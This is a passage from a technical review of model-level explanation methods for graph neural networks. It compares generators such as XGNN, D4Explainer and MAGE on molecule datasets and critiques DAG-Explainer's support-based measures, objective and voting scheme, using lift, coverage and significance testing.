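For the mutagenic class of MUTAG, GIN-Graph's hundred best graphs had an average validation score of 0.876, compared with 0.417 for GNNInterpreter's. For the best ten, the gap was much smaller, at 0.984 to 0.912. The validation score favors GIN-Graph because it rewards a realistic number of edges, which GNNInterpreter is not designed to produce.

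For this comparison, Yue and colleagues loosened the filter to five standard deviations to avoid favouring their own method. On the non-mutagenic class, the accepted range is 0.90 to 1.34 edges per node. This still excludes nearly complete graphs, but chains of about ten or more atoms can pass. The strict filter therefore makes a real difference, but it was not used for these results.

They also tried 1,000 combinations of settings for GNNInterpreter and could not reproduce all of its published explanations, partly because the original synthetic datasets no longer existed. This is a reason for caution about its published results. They regard the NO2 and NH2 groups as strong evidence of mutagenicity, but on MUTAG neither GNNInterpreter nor GIN-Graph recovered both. GIN-Graph did at least produce graphs made mostly of carbon.

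D4Explainer, by Chen and colleagues, learns from whole graphs in another way. It is a diffusion model, meaning a network that learns to remove noise. In training, the program takes a real graph and flips edges at random, adding some and deleting others, until nothing of the original is left. The network learns to recover the original graph from any stage of this process. To explain a class, D4Explainer then works as follows:

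1. It starts from a random graph with a fixed number of nodes, where each possible edge is present with probability 1/2.
2. The network proposes K cleaned-up versions of the graph.
3. The classifier scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score for the class.
4. The program adds noise to that graph again, slightly less than before, and returns to step 2.

The last graph after T rounds is the explanation. The diffusion network generates graphs that look like the data, and the classifier is used only to select among them. On the Mutag classifier, with six nodes and K = 20, the average score was 0.524 with ten rounds and 0.832 with a hundred.

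D4Explainer's graphs with six, seven and eight nodes had average scores of 0.832, 0.856 and 0.920, all higher than XGNN's. They were also sparser. Chen and colleagues measure density by dividing the number of edges by the square of the number of nodes, and their figures only make sense if each edge counts twice. If so, D4Explainer's six-node graphs had 5 edges on average and XGNN's had nearly 10, while the averages for eight nodes were about 10 and 14. MUTAG molecules have about 1.1 bonds per atom, so XGNN's graphs are much too dense.

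Sparser graphs are not necessarily realistic, though. *D4Explainer* directly compares graphs with the data only for a different task, in which the method modifies existing graphs. For graphs that explain a whole class, it compares only score and density with XGNN. The noise also affects only edges, and Chen and colleagues leave node and edge attributes to later work, so the method does not guarantee that atoms obey their valency.

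A deeper difficulty with learning from whole graphs is that explanations are usually meant to be small, and a small structure does not look like a whole graph. Yue and colleagues found this problem in Motif, a synthetic dataset whose graphs have more than 50 nodes and whose classes depend only on which motif of four or five nodes a graph contains. When they removed the motifs, the classifier's accuracy on the four motif classes fell from over 99% to between 0 and 0.17%, so the classifier relies on the motif. But when they fed in the motifs alone, none of the pooled vectors came close to those of the full graphs. A generator that has to stay near the training graphs will therefore tend to miss the correct explanation. GIN-Graph, trained on the original graphs, produced a dense part corresponding to the motif, with a sparse graph attached.

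Yue and colleagues' solution was to prune the graphs before training the generator, repeatedly removing nodes that seemed irrelevant to the prediction. After pruning, GIN-Graph recovered all four motifs in the Motif dataset. But the generator now imitates pruned graphs, which the classifier never trained on. Pruning the molecular graphs in MUTAG tended to keep NO2 but could break the carbon rings, and Yue and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations lack a realistic chemical structure.

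### Building from pieces of real molecules

In *MAGE*, Yu and Gao (2024) attribute the invalid molecules to the size of the building blocks. A generator that adds one atom at a time has to go through many incomplete rings and can easily make a mistake in the process. MAGE instead builds with motifs, which are fragments that recur across the molecules, such as complete rings.

MAGE obtains these motifs by cutting real molecules at certain bonds. To find out which motifs matter for a class, it tries to rebuild each molecule's pooled vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of its motifs. It adjusts the weights until the classifier makes the same prediction from the mixture as from the molecule. MAGE doesn't use the motifs' own scores for this because a fragment can score highly for no good reason. A motif with a high weight in molecules that the classifier assigns to the mutagenic class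 gets a high value for that class. MAGE divides by the number of molecules containing the motif, so being common doesn't by itself raise a motif's value.

A second network then learns to assemble the chosen motifs. It first builds a tree that specifies which motifs to connect, then selects the molecule with the highest class score among those that fit the tree. The classifier still guides the result, as in XGNN, but the candidates are all arrangements of chemically sound parts.

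Yu and Gao compared the methods on six molecule datasets, including Mutagenicity, the collection of 4,337 molecules. They counted how many generated graphs were chemically valid and averaged the class scores over 1,000 graphs per class. The results for Mutagenicity were:

| Method | Valid, non-mutagenic | Valid, mutagenic | Score, non-mutagenic | Score, mutagenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 34% | 25% | 0.899 | 0.983 |
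| GNNInterpreter | 11% | 21% | 0.854 | 0.994 |
| MAGE | 100% | 100% | 0.998 | 0.994 |

For the mutagenic class, GNNInterpreter and MAGE have nearly the same average score, but about four in five of GNNInterpreter's graphs could not be molecules, despite its similarity term. Yu and Gao found that many of GNNInterpreter's graphs were disconnected, and suggest that the pooled vector reflects the atoms more than the structure. XGNN's limit on neighbours helped somewhat, but the rings it generated were often invalid.

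The size of the gap depends on the dataset. On the AIDS dataset, 92% of XGNN's graphs were valid for one class and 71% for the other. These percentages depend partly on a choice made by Yu and Gao, who assigned a default bond type before checking validity because XGNN does not generate bond types. MAGE reached 100% validity on all six datasets and had the highest average score in ten of the twelve classes.

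They also tried a simpler selection rule, keeping every motif that scored above 0.9 when given to the classifier alone. The average score on Mutagenicity fell only from 0.996 to 0.989. The more elaborate selection therefore adds little to the score, and the validity of the generated structures comes from the motifs and the way MAGE joins them.

### Changing a real graph

A generator can also start from a real graph and search for a small change that alters the prediction, which produces a counterfactual explanation. For a molecule classified as mutagenic, the generator might replace just one group of atoms. The difference between the two molecules explains the prediction, and the classifier still receives a whole graph, much as it did in training.

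A counterfactual can explain why a graph is acyclic by adding a single edge that closes a cycle, which a subgraph cannot do. Many earlier methods could only delete edges. Chen and colleagues give an example from Tree-Cycle, a dataset whose classes are trees and cycles. An older method deletes edges around a node labelled "tree" until the classifier predicts "cycle", even though the graph still has no cycle. The prediction changes only because the damaged graph is so unlike the training data. D4Explainer can add edges, and it completes an actual cycle.

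For this task Chen and colleagues did measure closeness to the data. They compared generated and real graphs by the number of neighbours per node, how often neighbours are joined to each other, and the spectrum, a mathematical summary of the adjacency matrix. Of the ten methods, D4Explainer produced the graphs closest to the real ones on two of three molecule datasets. On the third, Mutag, an older method did slightly better, with a total distance of 0.138 against 0.142. These averages show that the generated graphs resemble the real ones overall, but not that any particular graph is a possible molecule.

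Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, criticise D4Explainer for treating a bond as merely present or absent, since a single and a double bond can make different molecules. Their diffusion model, GDCE-I, handles both atom types and bond types. A diffusion model makes its choices partly at random, so to keep the change small, GDCE-I works backwards from the original molecule to find random numbers with which the model would reproduce that molecule exactly. It then runs the model again with the same random numbers but with the other class as the target. Most of the molecule stays the same, and the changes are mainly those needed for the new class.

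Bechtoldt and Bender also argue that closeness to the data is not enough, because a realistic molecule can still change the prediction through a quirk of one network's weights. To detect this, they train a second network to imitate the classifier and check whether its prediction changes too. Suppose a method tries to change the prediction for 100 molecules and succeeds for 80, and 60 of those also change the second network's prediction. Its "non-adversarial rate" is 60/80 = 0.75, and its "non-adversarial flip rate", which also counts the failures, is 60/100 = 0.60. For molecules, they also report how many results a chemistry program accepts as valid. They report that GDCE-I outperformed earlier methods by a large margin across four datasets.

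The second network would also be useful for checking XGNN's structures. If a strange cluster of atoms scores 1.0 on the original classifier but 0.1 on the second network, which imitates it, the high score reflects an accident of training.

A counterfactual for one molecule does not explain a class. Hu and Liu (2026), in *GCFX*, therefore generate many and select a few to represent the classifier's general behaviour. Their network encodes each graph twice, once with its true class and once with the opposite class, and uses the second encoding to produce a changed version. A changed graph G* counts as an explanation of G if

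$$f(G^*) \neq f(G) \quad \text{and} \quad \omega(G^*, G) \le \delta$$

where ω is the cost of turning one graph into the other and δ is a limit on that cost. The final step looks for a small set of changed graphs that together explain as many real graphs as possible. This ties the explanation to the data in a way that XGNN's does not. A generated structure that is far from every real graph explains none of them, and the selection leaves it out. Hu and Liu report better coverage than existing methods at a low cost of change.

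### Which tests the generators pass

Few of these methods secure any of the tests outright. Most only make a good result more likely.

| Method | Obeys valency | Statistically close | Resembles a whole training graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | Has a rule for it, but often fails | No | No |
| GNNInterpreter | No | Encourages a similar pooled vector | No |
| GIN-Graph | No | Yes for edges per node, with the filter on | Trains for it, unless pruning comes first |
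| D4Explainer, for a class | No | Trains for it, on edges only | Unlikely with six to eight nodes |
| MAGE | Yes, in every test | Trains for it | Trains for it |
| GDCE-I | Trains for it | Trains for it | Likely, since it starts from a real graph |
| GCFX | No guarantee | Trains for it | Likely, within the cost limit |

None of these methods guarantees that the structures it generates occur in the data, and most of their purposes do not require it. A counterfactual is meant to differ from the original graph, and it can be useful even if that molecule has never been recorded. MAGE comes closest, because it takes each motif from a real molecule. But it can join a ring from one molecule to a group from another, and the result may be a valid compound that no molecule in the dataset contains.

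A VF2 search would show whether the generated structures occur in the data. The main comparisons for the later generators instead report scores, validity, density or similarity, which don't show how many of the structures do.

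## Support, denial, self-support and self-denial

A program can search every graph in the dataset for the structure with VF2, record the class the classifier assigns to each graph, and count how often the structure and the class occur together. Lv and Chen build four measures from these counts.

### Definitions

An explanation e = (s, c) pairs a structure s with a class c. Let $I$ be the set of all graphs in the dataset and $I_c$ the graphs that the classifier assigns to c. Then

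$$\text{support}(e) = \{g \in I_c : s \sqsubseteq g\}, \qquad \text{denial}(e) = \{g \in I \setminus I_c : s \sqsubseteq g\}$$

Support contains the graphs that have the structure and get the class it explains. Denial contains the graphs that have the structure and get another class. The other two measures are ratios:

$$\text{Self-sup.}(e) = \frac{|\text{support}(e)|}{|\text{support}(e)| + |\text{denial}(e)|}, \qquad \text{Self-den.}(e) = 1 - \text{Self-sup.}(e)$$

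If a structure occurs in eight molecules that the classifier labels mutagenic and two that it labels non-mutagenic, the structure's self-support is 0.8 and its self-denial is 0.2.

Self-denial adds no information to self-support, since each is one minus the other, but printing both helps to catch misprints. In one row of Lv and Chen's results, the two numbers are 0.467 and 0.531, which add up to 0.998 instead of 1. A figure gives the self-support of the same explanation as 0.469, which would make the total 1.

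The classes in these formulas are the classifier's predictions, not the true labels. If the classifier mistakes a harmless molecule for a mutagenic one, that molecule counts as support for every mutagenic explanation it contains. This makes sense when the aim is to explain the classifier, including its mistakes. A chemist who wants to know what makes molecules mutagenic should use the true labels instead.

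The published numbers nevertheless seem to come from the true labels. One structure that occurs in every MUTAG molecule has a self-support of 0.665, which is 125/188, the true share of mutagenic molecules. The GCN it explains has an accuracy of 0.963, which means seven errors if accuracy was measured on all 188 molecules. Because seven is odd, false positives and false negatives can't be equal in number, so the GCN can't classify exactly 125 molecules as mutagenic. The closest possible ratios are 0.660 and 0.670. Similarly, a star-like structure in Is_Acyclic has a self-support of 0.826 for both the GCN and the GIN, although the two networks have different accuracies and so can't agree on every graph. With classifiers this accurate, the difference between using true labels and predictions is small, and the calculations below use the true counts of 125 mutagenic and 63 non-mutagenic molecules.

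For a structure that is absent from the data, support and denial are both empty, so self-support is 0/0 and the counts give no evidence for or against the structure. The tables therefore show "OOD" for XGNN instead of a number. Showing 0 would be wrong, because a self-support of 0 means that the structure occurs, but only in graphs of other classes.

### The carbon ring with NO2

GNNExplainer's carbon ring with NO2 occurs in 114 of the 125 mutagenic molecules and 53 of the 63 others, so its self-support is

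$$\frac{114}{114 + 53} = 0.683$$

The ring is only weak evidence that a molecule is mutagenic. Of all 188 molecules, 125 are mutagenic, a base rate of 66.5%. Among molecules with the ring, the share is 68.3%.

A structure found in every molecule can't distinguish between any of them, yet it has a support of 125 and a denial of 63, so its self-support equals the base rate. Lv and Chen report this result for the structure that Glocal found for the GCN, which has a class score of 1.000 and a self-support of 0.665. An uninformative explanation of the mutagenic class can therefore have a self-support of 0.665, and the ring's is barely higher.

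Glocal's structure for the GIN has a class score of 0.959, but its self-support is only 0.333. A molecule with this structure is half as likely to be mutagenic as a molecule picked at random, so the structure is evidence against the class it is supposed to explain.

The base rate also makes fixed thresholds unreliable. When Lv and Chen tune DAG-Explainer, they require a self-support above 0.5. On MUTAG, a structure with a self-support of 0.6 would pass, even though it is relatively more common in non-mutagenic molecules.

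### Confidence and lift

Researchers who study shopping data met this problem long ago. They look for association rules such as {bread, butter} ⇒ {milk}, meaning that customers who buy bread and butter tend to buy milk too. The confidence of a rule X ⇒ Y is the share of purchases with X that also include Y. If each graph counts as a purchase, X stands for "contains the structure" and Y for "gets the class", then confidence is the same thing as self-support. (The support of an association rule is usually a share of all purchases, so for the ring it would be 114/188 = 0.61.)

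The standard correction for the base rate is lift, which divides the confidence by the base rate:

$$\text{lift}(e) = \frac{\text{Self-sup.}(e)}{|I_c| / |I|}$$

A lift of 1 means the structure carries no information about the class. The ring has a lift of 1.03, Glocal's structure for the GCN has 1.00, and its structure for the GIN has 0.50.

Lift can reverse a ranking by self-support. In Highschool, a windmill-shaped structure that Glocal found for the high-risk epidemic occurs in 66 graphs of that class and 37 graphs of the ordinary class. Its self-support, 66/103 = 0.641, is lower than the ring's. Lv and Chen don't give the sizes of the two classes, but if they are equal, the base rate is 0.5 and the windmill's lift is 1.28, which makes it clearly more informative than the ring. With equal classes, a structure unrelated to the class would show a split at least this favourable to the high-risk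 class about 0.3% of the time or less.

Lv and Chen present the windmill as an example of an explanation that fails to separate the classes. But of DAG-Explainer's two explanations for the high-risk class, one has a self-support of only 0.6 and the other has 1.0. Their table gives the average, 0.8.

The highest possible lift is one divided by the base rate. The maximum is 1.50 for the mutagenic class and 2.98 for the non-mutagenic class, so comparing lifts between classes can mislead.

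*ARM-Explainer* (Sharman and Hassini, 2025) uses association rules to explain a GNN directly. The GNN tackles the problem of finding a graph's maximum clique, the largest group of nodes that are all connected to one another. It gives each node a probability of belonging to this group. Sharman and Hassini sort the nodes of each graph into fifths, both by this probability and by features such as the number of neighbours, and then search for rules that connect the features to the probability.

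In one of their rules, nodes in the lowest fifth by number of neighbours tend to be in the top fifth by probability. The rule has a confidence of 0.499, and the base rate is 0.2 because only a fifth of all nodes can be in the top fifth, so the lift is 2.497. On a different collection of graphs, from Twitter, the relationship is reversed, and nodes with many neighbours tend to get a high probability. That rule has a confidence of 0.283 and a lift of 1.414.

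Here too, the lift depends on which nodes the base rate is computed over. Sharman and Hassini write that they kept only the nodes in the top and bottom fifths by probability. The base rate among those nodes would be 0.5, so a rule with a confidence of 0.499 would have a lift of 1.0, making it worthless. The published lifts only fit a base rate computed over all nodes. ARM-Explainer's rules describe features of single nodes, so it can't replace a method that finds subgraphs, but the same calculation works for any structure whose occurrences a program can count.

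### Rare structures

Neither self-support nor lift considers coverage, the share of the class that contains the structure. Suppose one structure occurs in two mutagenic molecules and nowhere else, while another occurs in 100 mutagenic molecules and 5 others. The first has the higher self-support, 1 compared with 0.952, but covers only 1.6% of the class. The second covers 80%, so it is far more informative about how the classifier behaves.

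Lv and Chen reward the total number of graphs covered when they choose explanations, but their results tables omit this number. A self-support of 1.000 for the mutagenic class could therefore mean that the structures occur in 2 molecules or in 80.

A perfect self-support on two molecules may also be pure luck. Suppose a structure has nothing to do with the class and occurs in k of the 188 molecules. The probability that all k are mutagenic is

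$$\frac{\binom{125}{k}}{\binom{188}{k}}$$

For k = 2 this is (125 × 124)/(188 × 187) = 0.44, and for k = 5 it is 0.13. It first falls below 0.05 at k = 8. Lv and Chen's frequency threshold of 1% allows structures that occur in only two molecules. Out of 100 such structures with no connection to the class, we would expect about 44 to have a self-support of 1.

The calculation probably overrates rare structures because it treats the molecules as independent draws. Two molecules that share an unusual group of seven atoms are often alike in other ways, and a classifier will tend to put them in the same class because of those other similarities alone.

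The table compares the ring with four invented cases. The last column gives the probability that a structure unrelated to the class would do at least as well by chance.

| Structure | Mutagenic | Others | Self-support | Lift | Coverage | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon ring with NO2 | 114 | 53 | 0.683 | 1.03 | 91.2% | 0.11 |
| In every molecule | 125 | 63 | 0.665 | 1.00 | 100% | 1 |
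| In two mutagenic molecules | 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.50 | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| In five mutagenic molecules | 5 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.50 | 4.0% | 0.13 |
| Common and mostly mutagenic | 100 | 5 | 0.952 | 1.43 | 80.0% | Below 0.000001 |

Lift doesn't solve the problem of small counts, and may make it worse. *New probabilistic interest measures for association rules* (2008) tested lift on simulated purchases in which any patterns were random noise, and still found 50 rules with a lift above 2. The rules with the highest lift were always close to the user-set minimum support, so a slightly different minimum would have put different rules at the top. A minimum count is the usual protection, but the 1% threshold on MUTAG is too low to help much. The 10% threshold on Highschool is much safer.

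### Correcting for a large search

A significance test asks how surprising the counts would be if the structure and the class were unrelated. Sugiyama, Llinares López and colleagues (2014), in *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction*, use Fisher's exact test. Let n and n′ be the sizes of the two classes, and x and x′ the numbers of graphs in each that contain the structure. If structure and class are unrelated, the probability of this exact split is

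$$q(x) = \binom{n}{x}\binom{n'}{x'} \Big/ \binom{n+n'}{x+x'}$$

The p-value, shown in the last column of the table, is the total probability of the observed split and all splits that favour the class even more. For the ring it is 0.11, or 0.23 if surprising results in either direction count. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the ring's small advantage in mutagenic molecules could easily be chance.

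The test has to be stricter when a program searches through many structures, because some will look good by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of structures tested, so with 1,000 structures the limit is 0.00005. A structure that occurs only in mutagenic molecules would then have to occur in at least 23 of them to pass.

This is too strict if most of the structures never had a chance of passing. A structure found in two molecules can't reach a low p-value however the two are classified, so it can't produce a false discovery either. Sugiyama and colleagues use this fact to shrink the correction:

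1. For each number of occurrences, they compute the lowest p-value that a structure with that many occurrences could possibly reach.
2. They discard the structures that could not pass even in this best case.
3. They divide 0.05 by the number of structures that remain.

The limit in step 2 depends on how many structures remain, so the program raises the required number of occurrences one at a time until the limit and the number of remaining structures are consistent. On MUTAG, with structures of up to seven atoms, a structure must occur in at least ten molecules to remain in the test. A structure that occurs in exactly ten can pass the limit only if all ten belong to the smaller, non-mutagenic class. The probability that all ten are mutagenic by chance is 0.015, which is too high to pass.

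The search is large, as the same results imply that over 700 structures of up to seven atoms occur in at least nine MUTAG molecules. Unlike Sugiyama and colleagues, Lv and Chen do not distinguish bond types, which merges some of these structures, but they also accept much rarer ones.

On MUTAG, this correction identified thousands of significant subgraphs that the Bonferroni correction missed. Many of these must overlap, since a significant structure usually has parts and extensions that are significant too. Sugiyama and colleagues use the overlap to relax the correction further. They shuffle the class labels 1,000 times and see how low the p-values get when the subgraphs have no real association with the class.

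They test for a connection with the true labels because they want to learn about the molecules. Replacing the labels with the classifier's predictions would turn their method into a test of self-support. Lv and Chen do not run such a test on their explanations.

A low p-value alone doesn't make a good explanation. If MUTAG were ten times as large and the ring occurred in the same percentages of both classes, the ring's p-value would be far below 0.001, but its lift would still be 1.03. A convincing explanation needs a low p-value, a high lift and reasonable coverage.

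### Checking on new graphs

Another way to guard against structures that score well by chance is to search for candidates in one part of the data and count them in another. Lv and Chen calculate self-support on the same graphs they take the candidates from, so a structure that gets a perfect value by chance keeps it.

*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines several structures into rules for each class and checks the rules on new graphs. Its measure, data-grounded fidelity, is the share of these test graphs on which the rules give the same answer as the classifier. A graph counts as a failure if no rule applies or if the rules for two classes apply at once. On Mutagenicity, LogicXGNN's rules agreed with the classifier 81.4% of the time, compared with 65.9% for GraphTrail.

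This measure also gives a number where self-support would be 0/0. The BBBP dataset records which compounds can cross from the blood into the brain. None of the structures in GraphTrail's rules for it was a valid fragment from the data, so they couldn't match any molecule. GraphTrail has rules for only one class and puts molecules that don't match them in the other, so it got all of one class right and all of the other wrong. Its fidelity was 50%, the base rate when both classes count equally.

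LogicXGNN scored 85.3% on BBBP, but its rules were right for 98.2% of one class and only 47.9% of the other. These average 73% rather than 85.3%, so the two results probably come from different settings or weight the classes differently, and LogicXGNN's lead over GraphTrail may be smaller than it looks. The paper's introduction reports that none of GraphTrail's structures on Mutagenicity was chemically valid, but a later table lists 61.9% as valid, so the BBBP result is the clearer example of explanations that match nothing.

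Data-grounded fidelity measures a set of rules as a whole. A set can score well even if one of its rules is supported by only two molecules, so the measure doesn't replace testing each structure.

### Structures that are missing

In Is_Acyclic, self-support can be low even for a sensible explanation. Lv and Chen's method explains the acyclic class with a five-edge star-like structure. This structure has a self-denial of 0.174 because wheels contain stars, while the explanations for the cyclic class have a self-denial of 0.

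The star looks better when compared with the base rate. The method's three-node explanation for the acyclic class must be a path, the only connected three-node graph without a cycle. Such a path occurs in practically every graph in the dataset, so its self-support of 0.536 should be the base rate. The star's lift is then 0.826/0.536 = 1.54, out of a possible 1.87.

The star's denial depends heavily on which cyclic graphs the dataset includes. If the structure is a plain star with five arms, it needs a node with at least five neighbours, which grids, rings and circular ladders don't have. Without the wheels, the star would have a self-support of 1, but it would explain no better what makes a graph acyclic. Adding the right edge to any acyclic structure produces a cyclic graph that contains it, so the structure's denial only shows whether the dataset includes such a graph.

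A rule that can refer to a missing structure avoids this. "No ring, therefore acyclic" has a confidence of 1 and covers the whole class. Geng and colleagues obtain such rules by recording which patterns occur in each graph and training a decision tree on the resulting table of ones and zeros. Each split in the tree tests whether a pattern is present, so the rules can use a pattern's absence as well as its presence. They give a small example in which graphs belong to one class if some node has exactly two neighbours and to the other if no node does.

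Rules can also combine structures. In the synthetic dataset BAMultiShapes, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains at least two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. Suppose each shape occurs independently in half of the graphs. Then half of all graphs belong to class 1, but three quarters of the graphs with a house do, because they need only one of the other two shapes. So a house has a self-support of 0.75, and a house and a wheel together have a self-support of 1. Measuring only single structures would miss the rule. LogicXGNN recovered it in full once its decision tree was ten levels deep.

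*Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2025) also allows rules about missing structures. The method selects structures for its rules by taking a structure's average count in graphs of the class and subtracting its average count in all other graphs. If a structure is counted at most once per graph, this difference is 0.912 − 0.841 = 0.071 for the ring and 0 for a structure found in every molecule. It is 0.016 for the structure found in two mutagenic molecules and 0.72 for the one found in 100 mutagenic molecules and 5 others. The difference accounts for both the base rate and coverage, and it ranks the five cases in the table more sensibly than self-support or lift. A strongly negative difference marks a structure whose absence points to the class.

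### Whether the classifier uses the structure

All these measures count how often a structure and a prediction occur together, but the classifier may be responding to something else that tends to appear in the same molecules. If a certain ring and a chlorine atom always appear in the same molecules, they have the same support and denial, and the measures cannot show which of them affects the prediction.

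To find out, one can remove part of the molecule and see whether the prediction changes. In 2026, Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *CastX*, combined this idea with a significance test for each edge of a graph:

1. The program makes altered copies of the graph by randomly adding and removing a few edges. These copies form the cohort.
2. It measures how strongly each copy supports the original prediction, first with the edge in question and then without it.
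3. It computes the difference between the two averages.
4. It pools all the measurements, repeatedly splits them at random into two equal groups, and computes the difference between the groups each time.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one. The edge stays in the explanation if this is below 0.1.

In one example, removing a bond between two carbon atoms had an effect of 0.35 in the original molecule but only 0.03 on average across the cohort. Its p-value was 0.5, so CastX dropped the bond. An explainer that used only the original molecule would have kept it.

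The cohort seems to help a little. On Mutagenicity, Yu and colleagues retained different fractions of each explanation and checked how often the classifier still made the same prediction. CastX scored 0.95 on a summary of these results, compared with 0.93 for a version that used only the original graph. The gains on two other datasets were 0.03 and 0.02.

Everything in the cohort is a variant of one molecule, so a low p-value shows that an edge matters to the prediction for that molecule and others very much like it. It doesn't show how often the structure occurs in the rest of the class. The program can also generate any number of variants, and with enough of them even a tiny effect becomes significant. Sugiyama and colleagues can't enlarge their sample this way, because MUTAG has only 188 molecules.

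The limit of 0.1 is also generous for a method that tests every edge. In a molecule with 30 bonds that have no effect on the prediction, about three would pass by chance, and Yu and colleagues mention no correction for this. In another of their examples, CastX stopped pruning at a bond with a p-value of 0.076, which it would also have pruned under the more common limit of 0.05.

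## DAG-Explainer: choosing explanations from the data

DAG-Explainer, the method that Lv and Chen propose, does not generate graphs. It lists small structures that already occur in the dataset and selects a few of them for each class, using support and denial as well as the class score. The procedure has five steps:

1. A mining program called gSpan lists every structure of three to seven nodes that occurs in enough graphs. The minimum is 1% of the graphs on MUTAG and 10% on Is_Acyclic and Highschool.
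2. The classifier receives each structure on its own. The structures it assigns to a class become the candidates for that class.
3. A formula, J, rates any set of candidates.
4. A partly random algorithm looks for a set with a high J. The program runs it 1,000 times.
5. A vote over the 1,000 results determines the final set.

### Mining the candidates

gSpan starts with single edges and grows them one edge at a time. From N–O it might go on to O–N–O and C–N–O, counting the molecules that contain each one. If a structure falls below the minimum, gSpan abandons it along with everything that could grow from it, because a larger structure can't occur in more molecules than its parts do.

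gSpan can reach the same structure by several routes, such as building C–N–O by adding an oxygen to C–N or a carbon to N–O. To avoid counting the structure twice, gSpan writes it as a list of edges in the order a depth-first walk meets them, following each branch to its end before turning back. Most structures have several possible lists, and gSpan accepts only the one that comes first in a fixed order, similar to alphabetical order. *DS-Span* (2025), which introduces a newer mining method, attributes gSpan's efficiency to this coding and to the edge-by-edge growth.

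The mining step does not use the classifier, so the same list of structures can be used for every network trained on the same dataset. The second step uses the classifier to filter them. For example, the six-carbon ring scored 0.0028 for the mutagenic class, so it could only be a candidate for the non-mutagenic class.

The filter sometimes leaves very little to choose from. On Is_Acyclic, the GCN assigned every mined structure of five or seven nodes to the acyclic class, so the cyclic class had no candidates of those sizes. For the GIN, the best five-node candidate for the cyclic class scored only 0.505.

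### The objective

Lv and Chen rate a set of structures E with

$$J(E) = F(E) + \lambda_1 S(E) + \lambda_2 D(E) + \lambda_3 Z(E)$$

F is the average class score of the structures in E. The other terms are

$$S = \frac{|\bigcup_{e \in E} \text{support}(e)|}{|I|}, \qquad D = 1 - \frac{\sum_{e \in E} |\text{denial}(e)|}{|I| \cdot |C|}, \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{|E|}{|C|}$$

where I is the set of all graphs and C the set of all candidates for the class. S is the share of all graphs that belong to the class and contain at least one of the structures. D falls as denial rises, and Z falls as the set grows. The weights λ set how much each term counts.

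Suppose there are four candidates and 10 graphs, six of which the classifier assigns to the class. The last column gives J for each candidate alone when all weights are 1.

| Candidate | Class score | Support | Denial | J alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 1.0 | 3 | 0 | 3.05 |
| e2 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2.80 |
| e3 | 1.0 | 6 | 4 | 3.25 |
| e4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2.43 |

For e1 alone, F = 1, S = 0.3, D = 1 and Z = 0.75, for a total of 3.05. Suppose e2 occurs in two graphs of the class that e1 misses. Adding it gives F = 0.95, S = 0.5, D = 1 − 2/40 = 0.95 and Z = 0.5, for a total of 2.90, so e1 alone is better. A user who cares more about coverage could set λ1 to 2. The totals then become 3.35 and 3.40, so including e2 is better.

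e3 has the highest value in the table, although it occurs in all ten graphs and so carries no information about the class. It scores higher than e1, a perfect separator, because its four denials subtract only 4/40 = 0.1, while its three extra supporting graphs add 0.3.

The division by |C| causes this. One more supporting graph raises S by 1/|I|, but one more denial lowers D by only 1/(|I| · |C|). With equal weights, one supporting graph therefore offsets as many denials as there are candidates. Lv and Chen do not report how many candidates MUTAG yields, but if there were 1,000, a structure that occurs in all 63 non-mutagenic molecules would lose 63/188,000, or about 0.0003, from a total of between 3 and 4.

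This matters on MUTAG because the structure that Glocal found for the GCN is a real counterpart to e3. It scores 1.000 and occurs in every molecule. Two ideal structures would also score 1.000 and would together cover all 125 mutagenic molecules and no others. F and S would be the same for this pair as for Glocal's structure. Using two structures instead of one adds a penalty of 1/|C| in Z, while the denial of Glocal's structure adds a penalty of only 63/188 of that in D. With equal weights, the uninformative structure therefore gets the higher J, however many candidates there are.

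A large λ2 can correct this, so the quality of the explanations depends heavily on the weights. Lv and Chen tune them by coordinate ascent, which adjusts one weight at a time. They look for the lowest denial while requiring an average class score above 0.95, self-support above 0.5, and fewer structures than 10% of the number of graphs in the class. Lv and Chen do not report the final weights.

To save time, tuning uses a sample of 20% of the candidates for MUTAG and Is_Acyclic and 10% for Highschool. This may weaken the penalties in the real runs. If |C| is the size of the sample during tuning, the penalty for each denial and each extra structure is five or ten times as large in tuning as in the real runs. The results for the GCN on MUTAG are consistent with this. The size condition allows at most 12 structures for the mutagenic class, but the runs selected 18.5 on average.

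### Random picks and a vote

The number of possible sets doubles with each additional candidate, so 20 candidates give about a million. Lv and Chen state that finding the best set is NP-hard because J belongs to a family of functions that are hard to maximise in general. This argument does not prove that maximising J is hard, since such a family can also contain easy functions. The conclusion is still plausible, because choosing a few structures to cover as many graphs as possible is a well-known NP-hard problem.

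They use an existing algorithm, RandomGreedy, which builds a set step by step:

1. It computes how much J would change if each remaining candidate joined the set.
2. It puts the k candidates with the largest gains into a pool, leaving out any that would lower J. If fewer than k remain, it fills the empty places with dummies.
3. It picks one member of the pool at random, each with probability 1/k. A structure joins the set, while a dummy only uses up a turn.
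4. It repeats this until it has used k turns or every remaining candidate would lower J.

An ordinary greedy algorithm always takes the candidate with the largest gain. The parameter k determines how far RandomGreedy departs from this. Lv and Chen set k to ⌈(|C| + 1)/2⌉, just over half the number of candidates, so RandomGreedy chooses the first structure at random from the better half of the candidates.

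The example has four candidates, so k is 3, and the first pool contains e1, e2 and e3. If the algorithm picks e1 or e3, it stops, since any addition would lower J. If it picks e2, adding e1 or e3 would raise J from 2.80 to 2.90, so the next pool contains those two and a dummy. A single run can end with {e1}, {e3}, {e1, e2}, {e2, e3} or, if the algorithm picks two dummies in a row after e2, {e2}.

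Because the results vary so much, the program uses voting to choose the final set. Each run has one vote, split equally among the structures it selected. The program picks the set whose structures have the most votes on average.

In the example, e1 and e3 each get about 407 votes on average from 1,000 runs, and e2 gets about 185. Chance then decides between {e1} and {e3}, although J is clearly higher for {e3}, because the vote counts how often structures turn up regardless of J. If the aim is to maximise J, it would be simpler to keep the set with the highest J out of the 1,000.

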